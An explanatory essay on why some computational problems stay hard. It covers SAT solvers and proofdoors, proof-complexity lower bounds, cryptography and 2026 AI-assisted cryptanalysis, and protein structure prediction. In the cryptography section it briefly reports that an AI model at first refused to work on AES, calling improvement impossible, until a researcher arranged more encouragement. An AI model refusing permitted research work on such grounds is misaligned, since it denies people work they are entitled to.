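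The second figure is based on the 1,880 formulas left after Li and colleagues removed every formula that MapleSAT finished in zero seconds or failed to finish in 5,000 seconds. The prediction therefore doesn't show what separates the easiest formulas from the ones the solver can't handle, which is the main thing an explanation should cover. Pooling five kinds of formulas may also have raised the figure. If random formulas usually take longer than verification formulas, a measure that only identifies the kind will predict some of the difference in running time. Within individual kinds, R² was 0.94 for Agile formulas, 0.74 for verification formulas and only 0.48 for cryptographic ones.

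Even if modularity predicted solver performance well, that would not show that the solver uses it. Engineers who build modular designs may also make them simple in other ways, and the solver may benefit only from that other simplicity.

To isolate the effect of structure, Li and colleagues wrote a program that generates formulas with a chosen hierarchy. Increasing the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from five seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a hierarchy of four raised the time from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. But with the other settings fixed, both changes also add variables, so these experiments changed the formula's size along with its structure. The generated formulas also differ from industrial ones, for example in having smallest communities of equal size.

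Researchers have also tested *mergeability* this way. When a solver combines two clauses that share an entry, the entry appears only once in the result. For example, "x or a or b" and "not-x or a or c" give "a or b or c", which has three entries. Two clauses of the same length that shared only the variable x would give four. Frequent merging keeps learned clauses short, and short clauses rule out more assignments. In experiments that Li and colleagues cite, increasing mergeability while keeping most of the formula the same significantly affected solving time. Mergeability was also among Li and colleagues' own five most useful predictors. However, according to Singh and colleagues, it is unclear whether industrial formulas consistently have high mergeability.

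Experiments that change the solver instead of the formula give better evidence about cause. Ansótegui and colleagues built a preprocessor that finds communities, uses a solver to learn clauses connecting pairs of them, and adds these clauses to the formula before the main search. The preprocessor improved the performance of several solvers, especially on satisfiable formulas. This shows that solvers can benefit from information about communities, but not that ordinary solvers were already benefiting from community structure.

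Zulkoski and colleagues compared restart policies on 2,145 Agile formulas. MapleSAT took 18.1 seconds on average when it never restarted, 8.6 with its standard policy and 6.1 when it restarted after every conflict. The backdoors in these runs shrank in the same order, from 25% of the variables to 16% and 13%. Only the policy changed, so it caused both differences. But the size of the backdoor reflects which clauses the solver used, so it depends on the run as much as on the formula. Efficient search may therefore have produced the smaller backdoors, rather than the reverse.

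### Proofdoors

Singh and colleagues reviewed these proposals in March 2026 and concluded that no property yet both captures the structure of real formulas and guarantees short proofs or a fast search. They proposed a new property, the *proofdoor*, designed around the guarantee. It applies to unsatisfiable formulas, including those that engineers use to check that two circuits always give the same result.

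An engineer wants to confirm that a circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers always gives the same result for a + b and b + a. The formula describes two copies of the circuit, with the inputs swapped in one of them, and requires their outputs to differ. Trying every pair of inputs would take 2¹²⁸ tests, but a person can reason one digit at a time, as in adding by hand. The lowest digits of the two sums agree, and so do the carries from them. Whenever the carries into a position agree, the digits there and the carries out of it agree too. After 64 steps all the digits agree, which contradicts the requirement that the outputs differ. At each step, the person needs to remember only a little of the earlier work, chiefly that the two carries are equal.

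A proofdoor generalises this. It divides the clauses of a formula into a sequence of chunks, with a summary between each chunk and the next. A summary is a set of clauses that follows from the previous summary and the current chunk, and it mentions only variables that also appear in later chunks. The last summary contradicts the last chunk. Four numbers describe how good a proofdoor is:

- k is the number of chunks.
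- c is the largest number of clauses in any summary.
- s is the largest number of clauses from the previous summary that the solver needs to derive any one clause of the next. It also limits the size of the last summary.
- w is the largest *pathwidth* of any chunk. Pathwidth is like treewidth but measures closeness to a path instead of a tree.

Singh and colleagues proved that a formula with n variables and such a proofdoor has a resolution proof of size O(n·3^(w+s)·k·c). The resolution proof derives the summaries in order. To derive one clause of the next summary, it combines the current chunk, which has pathwidth at most w, with at most s clauses from the previous summary. Together these have pathwidth at most w + s, so by an earlier theorem the clause has a derivation of size O(n·3^(w+s)). There are k chunks and at most c clauses in each summary, which gives the factor k·c.

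Only w and s appear in the exponent, so a formula can have a large pathwidth as a whole and still have a short proof, as long as each chunk is narrow and each new fact depends on few old ones. If w and s grow no faster than log n, and c and k no faster than n, the proof has polynomial length. Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor within these limits *small*.

They then proved that small proofdoors exist for the realistic task of checking that floating-point addition gives the same result in either order. A floating-point number consists of a string of digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. To add two of them, a circuit compares the exponents, shifts the digits of the smaller number, adds, adjusts the result and rounds it. The chunks follow these stages, and the summaries record which wires in the two copies of the circuit must agree. The pathwidth of the whole formula is large, but w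 and s are constants, and c and k grow only in proportion to the number of bits. For the usual 64-bit format, with 52 stored digits and an 11-bit exponent, the bound is about 2.5 million times a constant. The theorem covers a simplified circuit that accepts only positive numbers and leaves out special values such as infinity.

Singh and colleagues proved that an idealised CDCL solver can refute a formula with small proofdoors in polynomial time. Their solver always makes the right guess, restarts after every conflict and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers choose variables by scores and delete most of what they learn, so they may not find a short proof even when one exists. Singh and colleagues also did not measure how many industrial formulas have small proofdoors. Community structure has been measured more broadly, but it has no comparable guarantee.

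They also proved that a bad division into chunks can make the summary exponentially large. One example is the formula for checking that xy equals yx for n-bit numbers, divided so that the first chunks contain everything except one of the two multipliers. These chunks require the two multipliers' outputs to differ, which can happen only if the remaining multiplier gives a wrong answer. The summary therefore has to express that this multiplier's output is not the product of its inputs, which takes at least 2ⁿ clauses. For 64-bit numbers, that is more than 18 billion billion. The same formula has a small proofdoor if the chunks cut across both multipliers and compare them piece by piece.

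Finding a good division may therefore be the hard part. Singh and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a formula has a proofdoor with given values of c, w, s and k, even when the chunks are given. But their proof uses the case of a single chunk, where the question is whether the pathwidth is at most w, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for formulas from arithmetic circuits specifically. They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether the family has proofs of polynomial length, though this doesn't rule out tests that work for many of the easy families.

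The multiplication example supports the idea that a more capable agent could gain by finding structure that others have missed. Researchers had conjectured that formulas for identities such as xy = yx have no short resolution proofs, until someone found such proofs by dividing the formulas into suitable chunks. A solver normally receives only a list of clauses, but an agent that also knows which circuit they describe could use the circuit's layout to choose the chunks, as Singh and colleagues did for floating-point addition.

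## Instances that stay hard: proof lower bounds and cryptography

The formulas for xy = yx have short resolution proofs, which someone found by dividing the formulas well. Other unsatisfiable formulas have no short resolution proof, so a solver that relies on resolution cannot refute large ones, whatever search strategy it uses.

### Three pigeons and two holes

The standard example is the pigeonhole formula. Call the pigeons a, b and c, and let a₁ be true if pigeon a is in hole 1. The formula has six variables and nine clauses:

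- "a₁ or a₂", "b₁ or b₂" and "c₁ or c₂", because every pigeon needs a hole
- "not a₁, or not b₁", "not a₁, or not c₁" and "not b₁, or not c₁", because no two pigeons can share hole 1
- the same three clauses for hole 2

If a solver puts pigeon a in hole 1, propagation forces both b and c into hole 2, which violates a clause. Putting a in hole 2 fails in the same way, so the solver only has to try both holes for a. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the formula still has only 420 variables, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to fill the holes with the first 20 pigeons, and simple backtracking may go through a large share of them.

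Clause learning helps, but not enough. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof for n + 1 pigeons and n holes has at least cⁿ clauses, for some constant c above 1. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later found a simpler argument, which gives a bound of 2^(n/20) for large n. It considers only arrangements where n pigeons fill the n holes and one is left over. In these arrangements "a is not in hole 1" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole 1", so every clause becomes a list of pigeon-and-hole pairs. Roughly, the argument then goes like this:

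1. A starting clause relies on at most one pigeon's need for a hole, while the final contradiction relies on every pigeon's. Each step combines only two clauses, so some clause in between relies on between a third and two thirds of the pigeons. Such a clause has to be *wide*, meaning that it lists at least a tenth of all the pairs.
2. Some pair therefore appears in at least a tenth of the wide clauses. Put that pigeon in that hole. Those clauses are now true and drop out, which leaves a proof for one pigeon and one hole fewer.
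3. If the original proof was short, repeating step 2 removes all the wide clauses while most of the pigeons and holes are still there.
4. By step 1, the remaining proof must still contain a wide clause. This is a contradiction, so the original proof was not short.

The lower bound 2^(n/20) is only 32 for 100 holes, which is no obstacle, but it is about 10³⁰ for 2,000 holes and about four million variables. Nordström (2013), in *Relating Proof Complexity Measures and Practical Hardness of SAT*, points out that lower bounds of this kind apply even to a solver that always guesses right, and that most simplification techniques can also be carried out in resolution.

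A person can refute the formula at once by counting, and a MILP solver can do so by adding up the inequalities. Resolution works with clauses, and a single clause can only list alternatives, so it can't express "at most 20 of these 420 variables are true".

Symmetry also makes the formula easy. Because the holes are interchangeable, any solution could be rearranged to put the last pigeon in the last hole. No other pigeon could then use that hole, which leaves a problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. With 20 holes, repeating this step 19 times reduces the problem to two pigeons and one hole.

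In 1976 Stephen Cook used new variables to get a similar effect. With three pigeons, one new variable means "a is in hole 1, or a is in hole 2 and c is in hole 1". If a is in hole 2, it in effect moves into the hole that c leaves. A second variable does the same for b, so the new variables describe two pigeons and one hole. The number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n, so the pigeonhole formula is hard for resolution but not inherently hard.

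The same is true of the odd-or-even network formulas that Verma used to test language models. In 1987 Alasdair Urquhart proved that these formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs on certain highly connected networks. But they are a kind of XOR-SAT, so a computer can refute them quickly by Gaussian elimination. Singh and colleagues write that lower bounds of this kind explain why solvers fail on both families.

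Theorists long expected the network formulas to be hard for *cutting planes* too, a method MILP solvers use to derive new inequalities. In 2020 Daniel Dadush and Samarth Tiwari found cutting-plane proofs for these formulas whose length grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Most theorists still believe that every proof method has some family of formulas it can't refute briefly, which would imply P ≠ NP.

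### Short proofs can be hard to find

A solver may also fail on a formula that has a short resolution proof, because it still has to find it. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that it is NP-hard to find a resolution proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest one.

"Automating Resolution Is NP-Hard" translates any formula F into a second formula that expresses, roughly, "F has a resolution refutation of at most this length". If F is satisfiable, it has no refutation, and a satisfying assignment for F leads to a short refutation of the second formula. If F is unsatisfiable, the second formula has no short refutation. A program that quickly found short refutations whenever they exist could therefore be used to solve SAT quickly.

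This is another worst-case result. The formulas in the reduction describe possible proofs, and the theorem does not rule out a program that finds short proofs for formulas that describe chips, for example by looking for small proofdoors.

For some mathematical questions, nobody knows whether a short proof exists. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether the positive integers can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. One program split a Boolean formula for the problem into about a million cases, and a CDCL solver refuted each one, which took around two days on 800 cores. They compressed the roughly 200-terabyte proof into a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it.

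The question can be stated in one sentence and has a lot of structure, but the known methods could not use enough of that structure to avoid a huge search. This failure is weaker evidence of hardness than Haken's theorem, because no lower bound rules out a two-page proof, and a better human or AI mathematician might find one.

### Making hard instances on purpose

Unlike most people who use solvers, cryptographers want their instances to be hard for everyone who lacks a secret key. In the RSA system, a user picks two large primes at random, publishes their product N and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who can factor N can read the user's messages.

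Factoring a number N can be translated into SAT. The formula describes a multiplication circuit, with variables for the bits of the two unknown factors and for every internal wire, and it fixes the output to the bits of N. A satisfying assignment contains the bits of the factors. Whoever made N by multiplying two known factors has such an assignment from the start.

In *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*, Hillel Wayne ran the solver Glucose on three formulas. One encoded a Sudoku, and another encoded the NP-complete problem of ordering cars on an assembly line. The third, called 58bits, was probably a factoring problem, though Wayne guessed this from its name.

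| Formula | Variables | Clauses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 729 | about 12,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Car sequencing | 48,491 | about 550,000 | 25 seconds |
| 58bits | 1,019 | 23,771 | unfinished after a night |

The Sudoku and 58bits are similar in size, but their running times differ by a factor of more than 500,000. Car sequencing, with nearly 50 times as many variables as 58bits, took less than half a minute. 58bits was also hard for solvers other than Glucose, since only 4 of the 55 solvers in a 2019 competition solved it within two hours.

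If 58bits does encode the factoring of a 58-bit number, however, a program written for factoring can solve it very easily. The smaller factor is below 2²⁹, so trying every odd number up to that limit takes about 270 million divisions, or a few seconds. As with the pigeonhole formulas, the difficulty would come from the solver's method. Wayne took the result as a sign that RSA was still safe, but an attacker would not use a SAT solver.

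The best published method for ordinary computers uses much more of the problem's structure. To factor 1,649, take 41² and 43², which leave remainders of 32 and 200 when divided by 1,649. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So 1,649 divides (41 × 43)² − 80², which equals 1,683 × 1,843. The largest common factor of 1,649 and 1,683 is 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. The *number field sieve*, which dates from around 1990, collects huge numbers of remainders that it can combine in a similar way. Its running time grows roughly as

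exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

which is faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but much slower than an exponential.

### Why NP-hardness does not make a code secure

NP-hardness would guarantee only that some instances are hard, but a cryptosystem has to be secure for almost every key its users generate. Its designers therefore need a problem that is hard on average under the distribution their key generator produces, and nobody has proved such average-case hardness for any public-key system.

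RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which is not known to be NP-hard even in the worst case. The list of N's prime factors is a short proof of either answer to the question "does N have a prime factor below k?" If this question were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability that a computer could check quickly, which few theorists believe. A fast factoring algorithm could exist even if P ≠ NP.

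In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman tried to base encryption on the NP-hard problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose the receiver's secret list is 2, 3, 7 and 14. Each number is larger than the sum of those before it, so a total of 23 is easy to break down. It must include 14, then 7, then 2. To disguise the list, the receiver multiplies each number by 17, takes the remainder after division by 31, and publishes the results, which are 3, 20, 26 and 21. A sender encodes the message 1, 0, 1, 1 by adding the first, third and fourth published numbers to get 3 + 26 + 21 = 50. The receiver multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder after division by 31 to get 23.

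In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time attack on the basic version of this system. Decoding arbitrary lists is NP-hard, but the system used disguised versions of easy lists, and Shamir's method recovers numbers that undo the disguise. The disguised lists had to keep some structure so that the receiver could decode messages.

Public-key systems in general need some such structure. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that people have found only a handful of mathematical objects suitable for public-key systems, and that too few researchers have studied them to rule out good attacks. Ciphers for people who already share a key can have much less structure, which makes them harder to break.

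### How the barriers held up in 2026

In an essay for Pebblebed, Keith Adams uses cryptography as his model for barriers against AI. He writes that serious people mostly don't worry that AI will break it, because complexity theory is such a strong body of mathematics. But no one has proved that factoring is hard on average, or that the newer problems used in post-quantum cryptography (meant to resist quantum computers) are. Those are conjectures, like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and AI systems began to test them seriously in 2026.

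HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and gave mostly organisational advice.

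HAWK uses a *lattice*, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Its public key describes the lattice in a disguised form, and its secret key in effect undoes the disguise. A symmetry of a lattice is a transformation that leaves the arrangement looking the same. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit an extra symmetry, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one. Of the two Claude agents that first looked into the idea, one rejected it as infeasible, but the other worked out how to use it.

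The attack lowers the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version published as a challenge, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. According to SC Magazine UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, recovering a key took about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. If running time is proportional to these step counts, the older attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same server.

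The new attack still takes exponential time. It roughly halves the exponent, so doubling the key size would restore the intended security, and the full-sized versions remain impractical to break. But longer keys would have removed most of HAWK's advantage over its competitors. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, which nobody had deployed, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

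The gain came from structure that people had missed, though finding it did not require fundamentally new mathematics. Green thinks Claude applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. People have found similar weaknesses too. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru noticed that a geometric theorem from 1997 applied to SIKE, an earlier candidate for a US standard, and their attack broke it in about an hour.

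Claude also improved attacks on weakened ciphers. A cipher repeats a scrambling step for a number of rounds, and the weakened versions use fewer rounds. For LEA, a cipher for small devices, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. For AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude made an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still can't be carried out in practice, because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker.

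Claude at first refused to work on AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve the existing attacks. It made progress only after a researcher arranged for it to get more encouragement. This is a small example of the bias Aaronson described, in which searches that seem hopeless never get tried.

### The RSA records

The factoring records of 2026 relied little on new structure. They were set on numbers that the makers of RSA published as challenges. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260 (260 digits, 862 bits) on 3 September. The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since February 2020.

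Accounts differ on whether AI helped Lu, who works at the AI company Cognition. Scientific American reported that he seemingly used none, but mentioned conflicting statements from Devin, Cognition's AI. According to the headline of kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak report, AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs) helped.

Claude's role in the next record is clearer. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 and published its two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Eisele explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so roughly 1,100 GPUs were running at a time. Ivezic adds that these GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

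This gain came from engineering, but the formula for the number field sieve shows how little engineering can achieve on its own. RSA-896 is only about seven times as hard to factor as RSA-250. A further thousandfold speed-up would extend the record to about 1,170 bits, while keys in use typically have 2,048. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, estimates that a 2,048-bit number is 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. Multiplying Weis's GPU time by that factor gives about a trillion GPU-years.

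### What still stands

The estimate for RSA assumes that nobody has a better method than the number field sieve. That assumption became doubtful on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the codes used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they involve more than faster code.

The companies did not name any system or publish their methods or the resources an attack would need. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main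 basis of older public-key systems, is affected.

The US standards for post-quantum cryptography remain in effect, and the companies said in their joint statement that the new findings do not cover them. Two of these standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. In November Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, far more slowly than cryptographers had thought possible.

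CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation against these standards than the earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The algorithm also needs a large quantum computer. CIRG still expects improvements and asks for more standards based on other designs, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure.

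The full versions of AES and LEA also remain unbroken. The result is mixed for Adams, because many of the barriers have held, but a more capable agent broke some of them at a modest price, and nobody could have predicted which ones from complexity theory alone. Even a barrier with sound mathematics can fail if programmers implement it incorrectly. Before the attack on HAWK, Claude had already found errors in several major cryptographic libraries that would let an attacker break the encryption without solving the hard problem.

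### An opponent who chooses the instance

The owner of an RSA key can respond to a better attack by choosing a longer key. Going from 2,048 bits to 4,096 makes decryption about eight times as slow with ordinary arithmetic, but it makes factoring by the number field sieve about 800 billion times as slow. This advantage disappears if someone finds a polynomial-time attack.

Choosing the instances is also not enough, because a designer can choose easy ones by accident, as Merkle and Hellman did. Defenders can use capable AI systems to look for such mistakes before they deploy a design, as happened with HAWK. Green considers 2026 a good time for AI to become skilled at attacking codes, because the world is already replacing its public-key systems.

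Attackers can make rare bad cases common outside cryptography too, even for problems in P. A web server usually stores the fields of a submitted form in a *hash table*, which decides where to put each field by a quick calculation on its name. Storing n fields normally takes about n steps, but it takes about n² if all the names lead to the same place, which almost never happens by accident. In 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that an attacker could choose such names and keep a server busy for minutes with one small request. Developers of several programming languages responded by adding a secret random number to the calculation, so that attackers could no longer tell which names would lead to the same place.

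## Protein structure prediction as a case study

Evolution has tended to favour proteins that fold easily, because cells need them in working shape quickly, whereas cryptographers and attackers look for hard instances. Naam listed some cases of protein folding as exponentially difficult. Gwern replied by pointing to AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that in 2020 predicted protein structures about as accurately as many laboratory experiments determine them.

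A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, drawn from 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate it from the amino acid sequence.

### Levinthal's count

In 1968 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids can take about five positions, the chain has 5¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁷⁰, possible shapes. Trying them all at 10⁻¹¹ seconds per shape would take about 10⁵² years (Karplus 1997), but most proteins fold within milliseconds or seconds.

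A large number of possible shapes doesn't prove that the right one is hard to find. Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, compare two network problems. The first is to find a route that uses every link exactly once, and the second is to find a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Both have exponentially many candidate routes, but the first can be solved quickly by a method that goes back to Euler, while the second is NP-complete.

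Folding would be easy if each of the 100 links could settle into its correct position independently, since trying five positions for each link in turn would take only 500 trials. Real links affect one another, so the difficulty of folding lies somewhere between that of this independent case and that of Levinthal's blind search.

### What the hardness theorems prove

Biophysicists usually assume that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest energy. Ngo and Marks proved that finding this shape is NP-hard for two typical energy formulas. They started from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. For the numbers 1, 3 and 2, they constructed a chain with three stiff segments whose lengths are in those proportions, each of which can point in one of two directions. The ends of the chain have fixed positions, and the chain can reach both without strain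 only if the segments pointing each way have the same total length. The segments of length 1 and 2 must therefore point one way and the segment of length 3 the other. A program that always found the lowest-energy shape could thus determine whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals.

This proof says little about real molecules, because splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums, like scheduling two machines, is hard only when the numbers are enormous. For a hundred 30-digit numbers, the chain would need about 10³² atoms. Ngo and Marks measured an instance's size by its number of flexible joints, and acknowledged that chain length might be a better measure for future work.

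Later proofs don't need such long chains. They use the *HP model*, which reduces the 20 amino acids to two kinds, H (water-repelling) and P (water-attracting), and places the chain on a grid without letting it cross itself. Each pair of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain lowers the energy by one. Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the chain HPPH as the simplest interesting example. On a flat grid it can take five shapes, ignoring rotations and mirror images. Only the one that bends into a square brings the two H's together, so it is the best fold.

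The HP problem is to decide whether a given sequence has a fold with at least a given number of H contacts. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this problem is NP-complete on a three-dimensional grid. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998).

These theorems cover every possible sequence of H's and P's, including ones that organisms may never make. Crescenzi and colleagues built their sequences to encode round trips through a network. The theorems also don't rule out finding fairly good folds. Hart's *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* describes a fast algorithm that always finds a fold with at least three eighths of the largest possible number of contacts, though a fold that misses more than half of the contacts would predict a protein's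 shape poorly.

Decades before AlphaFold, Ngo and Marks correctly concluded that, unless P = NP, an energy-minimising algorithm can be efficient only if it exploits properties of proteins that rule out constructions like theirs. In *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein*, Unger and Moult (1993) proved a similar hardness result for another grid model and suggested that natural folding is not a search for the lowest energy overall. If molecules found the lowest-energy shape for every possible sequence within seconds, they would be solving an NP-hard problem quickly.

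### Why natural proteins are special

A mutation that stops a protein from folding properly usually harms the organism, so the sequences that survive are mostly ones that fold reliably. Protein designers can also choose sequences that fold easily, whereas cryptographers need problem instances that are hard to solve. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's language models bind to their intended targets.

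The sequences of a protein's evolutionary relatives also contain clues to its shape. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, with a large amino acid at 12 and a small one at 80. A mutation that puts a large one at 80 makes the fit too tight, unless another mutation puts a smaller one at 12. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Researchers can use this correlation to guess that the positions touch, without calculating any energies.

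According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to rely on such statistics by around 2010, as it became clear that methods based only on physics would not reach atomic accuracy. They also used *templates*, known structures of related proteins. This extra information makes prediction a different problem from the NP-hard one, whose only input is a single sequence.

### The 2020 contest

John Moult, who co-wrote the 1993 hardness proof, also co-founded CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure give the organisers its sequence. Teams submit predictions before the structure becomes public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with it. Teams therefore cannot train on the answers or tune their programs to them, the way solver developers can with public benchmarks.

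Progress was slow for two decades. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes gradual improvement until 2016, mainly on moderately difficult proteins, while the hardest remained out of reach. Accuracy improved markedly in 2018, when deep learning began to have a large effect, and improved most in 2020, at the CASP14 contest.

CASP's main measure, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, giving a score from 0 to 100. To rank the teams, CASP converts each score into standard deviations above or below the average for that protein and adds up the results. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0 and that the next group, led by David Baker, had 92.1.

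A total like this depends on how well the other teams did, so the size of the errors is more informative. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the backbone of the chain, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the contest, described many of AlphaFold's models as "essentially indistinguishable" from the experimental structures.

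### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network trained on known protein structures. It makes a prediction in four stages:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that each column shows how one position varies. It also looks for templates.
2. A part of the network called the Evoformer works with two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions. If two columns vary together, the entry for that pair changes to suggest that the positions are close. The pair table in turn affects how the network interprets the sequences.
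3. The structure module turns the pair table into a three-dimensional model by moving and rotating the amino acids.
4. The network feeds its results back in as new input and repeats the calculation three times.

The Evoformer also uses the geometry of triangles. If positions A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The network updates each pair using every possible third position, so a few strong correlations can help settle many uncertain distances. For 100 amino acids there are about a million such combinations, far fewer than Levinthal's 10⁷⁰ shapes. The amount of computation grows roughly as the cube of the chain's length.

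The network learned other regularities from known structures, such as how chains usually bend and pack. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that AlphaFold can predict the structures of a small fraction of natural proteins well without any related sequences, which suggests that it learned some general rules of folding.

### Predictions in 2025 and 2026

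Yuan and colleagues concluded that predicting the overall fold of a single protein domain (a compact unit within a protein) is nearly solved. For every domain they assessed from the 2024 contest, at least one submitted model had the right fold. Most teams relied on AlphaFold 2 or its 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, and improved the results by finding more related sequences. The gain since 2022 was small, and CASP (2026) describes a possible plateau.

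The same approach succeeded at the next contest, whose results came out in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in single-protein prediction. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs and selects among their results.

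Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* holds over 260 million predicted structures. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report another 1.1 billion from ESMFold2, a model built on patterns in billions of sequences. Nobody has checked most of these predictions by experiment. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist, questioned how well ESMFold2 would do on proteins very different from known ones, since the first version had been weak on such proteins.

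### Where prediction still fails

Predictions tend to be less accurate when a protein has few known relatives. Viral proteins are a common example, though some are also hard to predict because they hold their shape only when bound to other proteins. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution with predictions for truly novel proteins, because most recent successes involve proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure.

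A protein may also have several shapes, and the right one can depend on what it binds to or where the chain ends. One target in the 2024 contest was a fragment of a viral protein. Cutting the chain probably made one section fold back and join a sheet. Most teams instead predicted a long helix there, which is what AlphaFold 3 predicts for the uncut protein. Groups of interacting proteins are even harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy.

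Some regions have no fixed shape, so no single structure can describe them. In another viral protein from the 2024 contest, many models showed a rigid helix where the experiment had found a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues think the helix might be a real alternative shape, but further experiments would have to test this.

A recent experiment shows more directly how much predictions depend on stored biological data. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked 12 general-purpose coding agents to predict structures from the 2024 contest without using specialised neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases, and 24.1 without it. Even with the databases, the agents scored less than half of AlphaFold 3's score on proteins for which they could find no template.

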